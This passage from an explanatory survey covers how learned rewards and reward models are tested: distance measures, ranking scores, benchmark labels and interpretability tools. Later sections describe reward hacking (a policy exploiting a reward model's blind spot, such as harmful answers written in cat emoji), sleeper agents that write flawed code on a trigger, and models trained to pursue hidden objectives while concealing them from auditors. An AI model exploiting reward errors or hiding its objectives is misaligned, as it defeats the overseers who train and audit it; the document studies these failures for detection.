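*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different weakness of EPIC, which has an upper bound on regret but no lower bound. A large EPIC distance therefore doesn't show that the learned reward would do any harm. Suppose a robot arm's attempts to place a cup succeed half the time. A reward of 1 for each attempt and a reward of 2 for each success have the same expected value, so they rank all policies the same way. EPIC can still assign a nonzero distance between such rewards because it compares individual outcomes.

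The STARC family (Standardised Reward Comparison) treats these rewards as equivalent too. One version replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the states S′ that can follow the action, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. A STARC measure then divides each result by its size and calculates the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank every policy in that environment the same way.

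Skalse and colleagues also use a stricter definition of regret, which considers any change of policy that does not lower the average learned reward, instead of comparing only the best policies. For the cups, suppose the arm can put them anywhere at each step. A policy that stacks them half the time and otherwise leaves them on the table has an average true reward of 1.5 and an average learned reward of 1. A policy that always sweeps them onto the floor has an average true reward of 0 but the same average learned reward. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore counts, and it loses 1.5 of the 2 points of true reward between the best and worst policies. The worst-case regret is 75%, even though stacking is the best policy under both rewards.

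Every STARC distance bounds this worst-case regret from above and below, up to constant factors. The worst-case regret is therefore small exactly when the distance is small. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound that works in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and all policies earn the same reward. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for a particular environment.

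Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between measured distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure. Estimates for larger environments can be poor. In a continuous robot-arm task, the distance estimated by sampling between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the correct distance was zero. The estimates still placed this copy closer to the true reward than three rewards that were actually different.

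DARD and STARC improve the measurement but still need the same reference. If the mistaken evaluator supplies that reference, both give the learned cup reward a distance of zero.

### Scoring how a reward ranks whole runs

Another way to compare rewards is to ignore their numbers and look only at how they rank complete runs. This is the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, from September 2026. It uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, adapted from a standard statistic for comparing rankings. (A trajectory is a recorded run.) The score is

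TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs of runs that the learned reward and the reference put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs that only the learned reward ties, and Y counts pairs that only the reference ties. The score is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If three runs end with the cups on the stack, the table and the floor, the learned cup reward gets two of the three pairs right and scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Against the mistaken evaluator's ranking, it scores 1.

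The runs should start from the same state, or at least from the same mix of starting states, so that shaping can't change the ranking. Similarly, for language models, every prompt is a new starting state. A reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt without changing its predictions. Comparing scores across prompts could therefore show differences that don't affect which answer to a prompt scores higher.

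The 2026 study used TAC to evaluate rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and controlling traffic. Besides the resources that training takes and the advantage of checking more than the top-ranked runs, the researchers give two reasons for not training policies. Finding an optimal policy was intractable because states were continuous and runs lasted up to 5,760 steps. They also wanted rewards that match people's aims rather than rewards that are easy to train on, and TAC measures that match directly.

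The scores revealed failures without any training on the learned rewards. In one method, a language model compared imagined outcomes using a written description of the goals. In another, a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. For one insulin objective, the first method scored 0.85 and the second 0.27. For one pandemic objective, they scored −0.43 and −0.37, so both ordered more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

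But the study still involved policy training, because its 500 test runs came from checkpoints of a policy that the researchers had trained on the true reward. They therefore needed the true reward both to collect the runs and to rank them. The score is also weak evidence about behaviour that appears in none of the runs, so a reward like Mirage could score well.

Muslimani and colleagues intended TAC for cases with no true reward, so they use a person's ranking as the reference. This can work well when the person can judge the runs. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them could see a TAC score, which measured how well their reward matched an expert's choices on 15 pairs of video clips. The other five saw the clips and each run's return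 but no score. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it.

The 2026 paper also trains rewards to maximise a smoothed version of TAC. It proves that, with unlimited data and in the limit where the smoothing disappears, the best reward is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones if the labels for every pair are wrong less than half the time. Occasional errors on close calls meet this condition, but an evaluator who consistently ranks the floor above the table does not. People can also fail it when mistakes are persuasive, as in the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues.

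### Trusting clusters of similar rewards

When there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues also suggest that developers learn several rewards with different methods or data, measure the distances between them and look for clusters. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods have produced similar rewards.

This is reasonable for errors that the methods make independently. A neural network may overvalue some state by accident, as in the grid experiments by McKinney and colleagues, but other networks are unlikely to overvalue the same state. The faulty reward will then be far from the others.

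The argument fails if the methods learned from the same mistaken people. Suppose three methods learn from the evaluator who prefers the floor to the table, and each assigns the outcomes rewards of 2, 0 and 1. The three learned rewards form a cluster with a distance of 0 between them, but each is 0.5 from the true reward. If a fourth method learns from somebody who ranks the outcomes correctly, its reward is 0.5 from the cluster and looks like the outlier, so choosing the larger cluster means choosing the wrong reward.

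In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this for groups of reward models or language-model judges. They write each judge's score as the output's quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus the judge's error. Adding any amount h to an output's quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores, and every disagreement between judges, unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether h is real quality or an error that all the judges share.

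They also use a standard formula for how much shared errors reduce the benefit of extra judges. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With ρ = 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never makes them equivalent to more than 2. Disagreement falls as ρ rises, so a tight cluster may mean either that the methods are accurate or that they share most of their errors.

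*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same limit in experiments with language models. Groups of reward models were much harder to exploit than single ones, especially when their members were pretrained separately. But policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors. A single outside judge is not enough, because random errors in that judge's scores look exactly like an error shared by all the others. Two outside judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the errors under study, which rules out two people who overlook the same mistake in a summary. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining sources that work differently, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate model.

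Clustering is therefore better at finding errors than at ruling them out. If two rewards meant for the same task lie far apart on moves that matter, at least one is probably wrong, and a developer can look for the cases where they disagree. A small distance is convincing evidence against errors only if the rewards come from evaluators who would have made different mistakes, for instance because one group watched a video of the robot and another measured where the object ended up.

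Gleave and colleagues mention a second use of clusters, which doesn't require the rewards in them to be correct. The regret bound applies between any two rewards, so some of what a developer learns by closely examining one member of a tight cluster should carry over to the others. This could save work, but somebody still has to recognise that preferring the floor is a mistake.

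## Scoring reward models on labelled comparisons

Nobody can write down a reference reward for summaries or chatbot answers, so researchers usually test a reward model on examples. They collect prompts with two or more answers each and label the best answer. The reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives that answer the highest score. When each prompt has two answers, guessing would get 50%.

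This reward-fidelity test takes much less compute than a policy-performance test because it requires no policy training. But the result depends on who or what supplied the labels, and it helps a developer choose a reward model only if reward models that rank test answers well also produce good policies when used for training.

### Where the labels in RewardBench 2 come from

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so they don't overlap with the standard tests used to judge trained policies. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

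Malik and colleagues wanted answers that are right or wrong by some standard, which differs between the six domains. They did not ask people which answers they liked, because such preferences are subjective.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models judged the answers and had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the rule |
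| Maths | 183 | A wrong result | Models voted on the result, then the researchers checked every example |
| Safety | 450 | Complying with a request that a model should refuse | A language model applied written criteria, then the researchers checked every example |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | The researchers produced the wrong answers by altering the question |
| Ties | 102 | Not being one of several correct answers | The researchers wrote the examples with help from AI models |

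Only the precise instructions have labels that come mainly from a program. The maths labels are also easy to trust, because the researchers could check them. One question gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80°, and the wrong answers call it obtuse. But checking by hand limits the benchmark to questions the researchers could check.

The factuality labels are less certain. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge the answers, discarded the roughly 30% of examples on which the two disagreed, and spot-checked the rest. Discarding those examples probably removed many of the hardest questions to judge. If both models missed an error in an answer labelled correct, a reward model that scored the answer lower because of that error could lose a point.

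Other benchmarks do use human preferences. One part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) uses votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, and HelpSteer3 uses the choices of expert annotators, who also wrote down their reasons. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels answers by what one particular user wants. Human reviewers rated the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting that user's criteria. The best reward model reached 75.94% in its strongest subject area. The reward models normally saw only the question and the answers, without the user's history, so they had little chance of knowing what that user wanted.

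### Choosing an answer and training a policy

A reward model can improve a language model's answers without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024; not the group that studied persuasive errors) compared how well accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, and calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy missed by training on a copy. Accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated with the outcome at 0.75 for best-of-N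 and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different outcomes.

The choice of test answers mattered too. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-N when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for reinforcement learning when it compared the best answers with middling ones. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, towards answers that only a test of high-quality outputs would cover.

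Malik and colleagues found a larger gap between the two uses. For best-of-N, they took 16 answers per question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, and had 113 reward models choose among them. Each reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. This makes sense because in both best-of-N and the benchmark, a reward model picks the best of several finished answers.

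They then used 17 of their reward models to train the same language model with reinforcement learning. Its average score on nine standard tests was 54.1 before training. The last two columns of the table use different sets of tasks, so their scores are not comparable.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 55.6–68.7 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
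| Three built on Llama | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark scores of the eight reward models in the first row span a range of 13 points, but the scores of their policies span only 1.2. The lowest-scoring reward model of the eight produced the best policy. A ninth reward model of the same kind scored 49.8 and still produced a policy that scored 60.2. The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but above about 50 points a higher score no longer meant a better policy.

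The three reward models that were best of the 17 at picking answers did worse, barely improving the policy. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same ancestor as Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should start from the same line of models as the policy. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

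The eight reward models may differ more than the flat results in the table show. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best version of the policy that they found across several training settings and stages of training. If a policy improved and then got worse, reporting its best version would hide the decline.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, observed such a decline. They studied reward models that are language models and write out their reasons before naming the better answer. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, matched the labels about equally often on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). They used each one to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose in both runs, but on other tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the average performance of the one trained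 with RRM-32B collapsed.

A reward model can agree with the label for the wrong reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the model compares a comforting answer with a cold, clinical one. It picks the comforting answer, which matches the label, but the reason it writes is that the answer has a bulleted list. A policy trained on verdicts like this may learn to write more lists instead of being kinder.

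Lai and colleagues therefore count a verdict only if the reasons also match a set of reference reasons. If s is the share of correct verdicts that have the wrong reasons, then

F-Score = label accuracy × (1 − s).

On HelpSteer3, s was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B. Their F-Scores are therefore 74.1% × 0.60 = 44.5% and 74.7% × 0.41 = 30.6%. The F-Score also correlated much more strongly with the performance of the trained policies.

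| Benchmark | Correlation for label accuracy | Correlation for F-Score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE (human preferences) | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These figures come from only seven reward models, and RRM-32B has a large effect on them. Without it, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for F-Score, calculated from the average policy performance that Lai and colleagues list for the other six. Checking the reasons still helps, but much of the published difference comes from RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. Such a collapse is what a developer would most want the test to predict, but one case can't show how reliably the F-Score predicts it.

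Gemini-3-Pro, a language model, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. In a check of 53 cases, its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro based the reference reasons on comments by human reviewers. For the other two benchmarks, it was given only the label and instructions to explain why the labelled answer was better, so if the label was wrong, it would have justified the worse answer.

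Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rely more on people. They split the written reasons of HelpSteer3's annotators into separate points and measured how many of these a model found on its own. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini found far fewer of the points. One task was to write advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a game called Tips. The model o3 noticed that one answer broke the limit and left out the game's name. o3-mini chose the same winner, but partly because that answer used emoji and had "Under 100 Characters" in its heading.

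Even the best models found only about 40% of the annotators' points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that human annotation remains necessary. But a model gets no credit for a real flaw that the annotators missed, and its written reasons may not have determined its verdict.

### How a small average error can lead to high regret

Two theoretical results help explain why accuracy predicts the quality of trained policies so unevenly. The first concerns answers that the test rarely includes. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a low average error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch.

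In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, some very unusual, such as one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, each containing a refusal and a harmful answer. The harmful answer is in ordinary English in 998 pairs and in the cat emoji style in the other two. The true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any harmful answer. The learned reward is the same, except that it gives 2 to harmful answers in the cat emoji style.

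| Answer | Number in the test | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, ordinary English | 998 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, with cat emoji | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward ranks 998 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 99.8%. Its average error over the 2,000 answers is (2 × 2) / 2,000 = 0.002. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will answer every harmful request with cat emoji and get a true reward of 0, the worst possible.

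More generally, if some bad policy produces only answers that are rare enough in the data, a reward model can overrate them enough to make that policy optimal while keeping its average error within the permitted limit. Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make their distance measure give a misleading result, had the same flaw.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the data give every possible output some probability. The guarantee requires the average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, to be less than p × L / √2, where p is the probability of the rarest output and L is the permitted regret. If the rarest output appears once in a billion and the permitted regret is 10%, the average error has to be below one in ten billion. Language models can write so many different answers that no realistic test could confirm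 an error that small.

The usual penalty for differing from the original model doesn't remove the problem. If the original model gives an answer with probability p, a new model that always gives that answer incurs a penalty of λ ln(1/p), where λ is the weight of the penalty. For a one-in-a-million answer, this is 13.8λ. Overrating that answer by 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average error, but the extra reward can easily exceed the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for standard RLHF.

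These worst-case results show that a reward model with a good score could be this bad, but not how often training produces one. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and offers the mismatch only as a possible explanation for failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

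Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates several answers and then shifts towards those that scored above average. If all the answers get nearly the same score, training changes the policy little, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean across the answers the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four summaries. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, from the worst summary to the best, so its accuracy is 100% and its variance is 0.000125. Another scores them 0.2, 0, 0.6 and 1, in the same order. It ranks the two worst summaries the wrong way round, so its accuracy is 83%, but its variance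 is 0.1475, more than a thousand times higher.

A difference like this can remain when both reward models use the same scale. The first might give low scores only to gibberish, which this policy never writes, leaving little of the scale to separate good summaries from mediocre ones.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. The inaccurate model only needs to score one good answer much higher than everything else.

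The variance of a reward model's scores depends on what the policy tends to write, so the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. No ranking of reward models by accuracy alone can therefore be right for every policy. The poor results of the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, but they don't show that low variance was the cause.

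In their experiments, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward. They made a copy that kept all its rankings, and so was perfectly accurate, but reduced the differences between scores. The copy's variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary learned rewards that were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. Training on the copy raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward.

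After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the researchers had deliberately included an accurate but slow reward model. With longer training, the gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Accuracy therefore affects whether training moves the policy in the right direction, and variance affects how fast. A developer can measure variance without labels by scoring a sample of the policy's answers. But high variance helps only if the scores are right. If a reward model scores persuasive errors much higher than plain ones, the policy will quickly learn to be persuasive.

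### What a high score certifies

Malik, Lai, Razin and their colleagues all judged these benchmarks by how well accuracy predicted the outputs of trained policies. For the dispute over testing rewards by behaviour, this is the most important fact about the benchmarks. Researchers needed those policies to discover that a reward model scoring 56 can be as good as one scoring 69, and that one scoring 73 can be worse than both. Labelled comparisons can help a developer reject bad reward models without training a policy on each one, but they don't replace tests of policy performance.

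The evidence that accuracy on labelled comparisons predicts how well policies perform also comes mostly from outputs that could be checked. Malik and colleagues' best-of-N experiment used questions on school maths, programming and general knowledge, among others. Razin and colleagues knew the true reward because they had chosen it. It is an extrapolation to assume that accuracy predicts policy performance equally well when outputs are hard to check.

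The labels for those outputs are also a problem. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs of summaries of 300-page reports, labelled by evaluators who haven't read the reports. They choose the better summary in 800 pairs, and in the other 200 they choose one that reads well but misreports a chapter. A reward model that copies these evaluators exactly picks the better summary only 80% of the time but scores 100%, so the benchmark ranks it above a model that always picks the better summary, which scores 80%.

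Checking the reasons as well as the verdicts could make this worse. Suppose the better reward model rejects a summary because it misreports chapter nine, while the evaluators rejected it for its dull style. The reward model's verdict is correct, but it also loses this point because its reason doesn't match theirs.

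## Inspecting the inside of a reward model

An evaluator who cannot judge a summary of a 300-page report may still know that the summary's score should depend on the facts in the report and not on whether it uses bullet points. If the evaluator could see what affects a reward model's scores, they might find a fault in the model without judging any difficult output.

For example, an inspector could take a summary of an insurer's report that says losses rose, and write a second version that says they fell. The two can't both be right, so if the reward model gives them the same score, the score doesn't depend on whether that claim is correct. The inspector can learn this without reading the report. If the scores differ, someone still has to read the report to find out whether the correct version scored higher.

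In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell argue for inspecting the reward as well as the policy, because a system's objective may be simpler than its way of achieving it. They expect this difference to grow as systems become more capable. In the same way, a passenger may be unable to predict which turns a local driver will take to the airport, but can predict that the driver will get there. The argument is weaker for language models, because developers usually build the reward model by adapting a language model. The objective may be simple to state, but the network that computes the score has billions of adjustable numbers.

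### Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs

A saliency map shows which parts of one input affect the reward. For an image, a program calculates how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and displays the results as a heat map. For a variant called an occlusion map, the program blurs one region at a time and records the change in reward. A person then has to decide whether the highlighted parts are the ones that should matter.

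Michaud and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply methods for interpreting neural networks to reward functions. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which appeared in one of two corners at random. The learned reward function received pictures of the grid before and after each move. The correct rule is to give 1 if the agent in the second picture covers the goal's position in the first. But a saliency map showed that the learned function depended almost entirely on the second picture. The researchers guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 1 whenever no goal was visible.

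The researchers tested the guess with counterfactual inputs, which someone makes up or edits to differ from normal ones in a chosen way. The output is the reward for each input. Whoever runs the test has to think of an informative change and know how the reward ought to respond. When the researchers removed the goal, the reward was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they put a goal in each corner, the reward was close to 0 when the agent reached one of them. Human error can't explain these results, because the function had learned from correct reward values for an expert's moves.

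However, the fault did little harm. In a grid with two goals, the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative for everything else, so reaching a goal still scored highest. Policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The fault would matter in a grid with an object that made all the goals vanish, because a policy could earn reward by touching the object.

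Similarly, in the video game Seaquest, the learned reward responded mostly to the on-screen score. Hiding the score made the reward much noisier, but a policy trained on this noisier reward still got a return of 540, compared with 934 from training on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues therefore call these methods conservative, since they flag many irrelevant differences along with the important ones. They also warn that the methods can miss faults, so finding nothing could give engineers a false sense of security.

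Counterfactual inputs can also test reward models for text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that proposes explanations for a reward model's scores and uses counterfactuals to filter them. Starting from 50 pairs of responses, the researchers identified six suspected shortcuts, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data designed to counter the shortcuts improved three reward models' results on two benchmarks for such biases. A person still has to decide what counts as a shortcut, because putting a number on uncertainty can add nothing to one response but may be what the reader needs in a forecast.

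### Scoring every one-word answer

Somebody has to choose which counterfactuals to try. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided this choice by having ten open reward models score every possible single-token reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 replies. The method uses only the scores, not the models' internals, but it doesn't test outputs that are difficult to judge.

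Two reward models from the same developer scored different answers highest, one "love" and the other "freedom". Both placed words for minority groups among the worst answers. In another comparison, users of a ranking website put "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Those users may not represent the public, but people can see the problem without special expertise.

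Christian and colleagues suggest that it comes from the training data, where words for these groups appear disproportionately in answers that annotators rejected as unsafe. The annotators may have been right to reject every one of those answers, so a reward model can learn something objectionable even from correct labels.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extended the method to 54 prompts and grouped words using lists developed by psychologists. Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The language models they were built on showed the same difference before any reward training.

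The researchers trained reward models from both families on identical comparisons. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed but did not close, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method preserved more of the original language model. The labels therefore don't fully determine what a reward model learns.

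We can't tell from the scores whether ranking "freedom" above "love" is a fault. Scores for one-word replies may also be a poor guide to how a reward model scores long ones, although the 2025 study found similar patterns when it searched for longer phrases with very high or low scores.

### Probes

The remaining techniques read activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether an answer is correct. To train one, a person supplies examples labelled for that property. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) used probes to measure how well reward models capture six kinds of preference.

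A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the network, but not whether the score depends on it. For example, a reward model's activations could differ between real and invented quotations even if its score depended only on tone.

When outputs are hard to check, a probe trained on evaluators' labels may learn to predict approval rather than correctness, just as a reward model can. A developer can instead train the probe on cases that are easy to check and hope that it works on hard ones. But finding out what a model knows when nobody can check the answer is an unsolved problem, called eliciting latent knowledge.

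Wen and colleagues found that a probe that had worked on another model did not carry over to their own. MacDiarmid and colleagues developed the probe in 2024 for a sleeper agent, a language model trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe needed only two training examples, one in which an AI answered yes when asked whether it was helpful and one in which it answered no. They subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other to get a direction, and the probe measured how far a new program's activations pointed that way. On the sleeper agent, it detected the flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%.

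Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. The network still worked well on the sleeper agent, but did little better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF. They conclude that misleading behaviour that emerges from training can be inherently different from behaviour that researchers plant, so success on planted flaws is weak evidence that a detector will work on ones that arise on their own.

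Chandna and colleagues dispute the training setup, in which the policy often lacked information it needed for its task. This may also have limited what the probe could find, since a probe can only detect distinctions present in the activations. The sleeper agent had to distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it, but a policy that can't tell whether its answer is right may have no corresponding difference in its activations. The probe's failure might therefore be weak evidence about whether a probe would work on a policy that answers wrongly despite having the information to answer correctly.

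The probe also read the policy's activations, not the reward model's. A much simpler check, swapping in a different story, could have exposed the reward model that never received the story, because its score would not have changed.

### Feature dictionaries

With a probe, somebody has to choose the property in advance. A feature dictionary instead breaks activations down into many candidate properties, which people can name afterwards. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, built one for reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes a list of activations x and computes

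z = TopK(W₁(x − b)) and x̂ = W₂z + b.

Here z is a list of 16,384 feature strengths, and TopK sets all but the 64 largest to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Since the autoencoder can use only 64 features at a time, each feature tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal.

The result is a set of numbered features, and somebody has to read the passages that activate each one and decide what it represents. To avoid reading about all 16,384, Shi and colleagues added up each feature's strength over the preferred answers (h⁺) and the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

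s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If h⁺ is 30, h⁻ is 10 and C is 20, then s is 20/60, or 0.33. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 that it rated 5.

On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points. That makes GPT-4o a reasonable substitute for the human raters, but it doesn't show that either understood the features. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as responding to content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material. But the feature's score was 0.59, and a positive score means the feature was more active in the answers people preferred. The feature may respond to any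 discussion of harm, including refusals, or the published score may lack a minus sign.

Changing the training data is a stronger check. Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the comparisons that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversed the labels on a small number of them and trained new reward models. The new models did much worse on safety comparisons but about as well as before on chat. The features were therefore useful for finding data that mattered for safety, whether or not their names were accurate.

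*SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to intervene in a reward model without retraining it. The method generates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the features that respond to the format, and suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found biases in five high-quality reward models, involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence, the order of answers and the styles of particular language models. A simple linear change to the activations could correct some of these biases but not others.

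### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover what a model had learned to pursue. They trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it did so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

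This result doesn't show how much access to internals helps, because Marks and colleagues also used techniques that rely only on behaviour. For example, they had the model write the user's next message or continue a text without the usual chat formatting. Either technique can reveal information that the model has learned not to give when it answers as an assistant.

*AuditBench* compares such tools on 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

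Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

Some of the easier models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a feature dictionary, because it got ideas for questions from features related to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that generated varied prompts. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but having a model write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the imaginary users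 often claimed to work at Anthropic.

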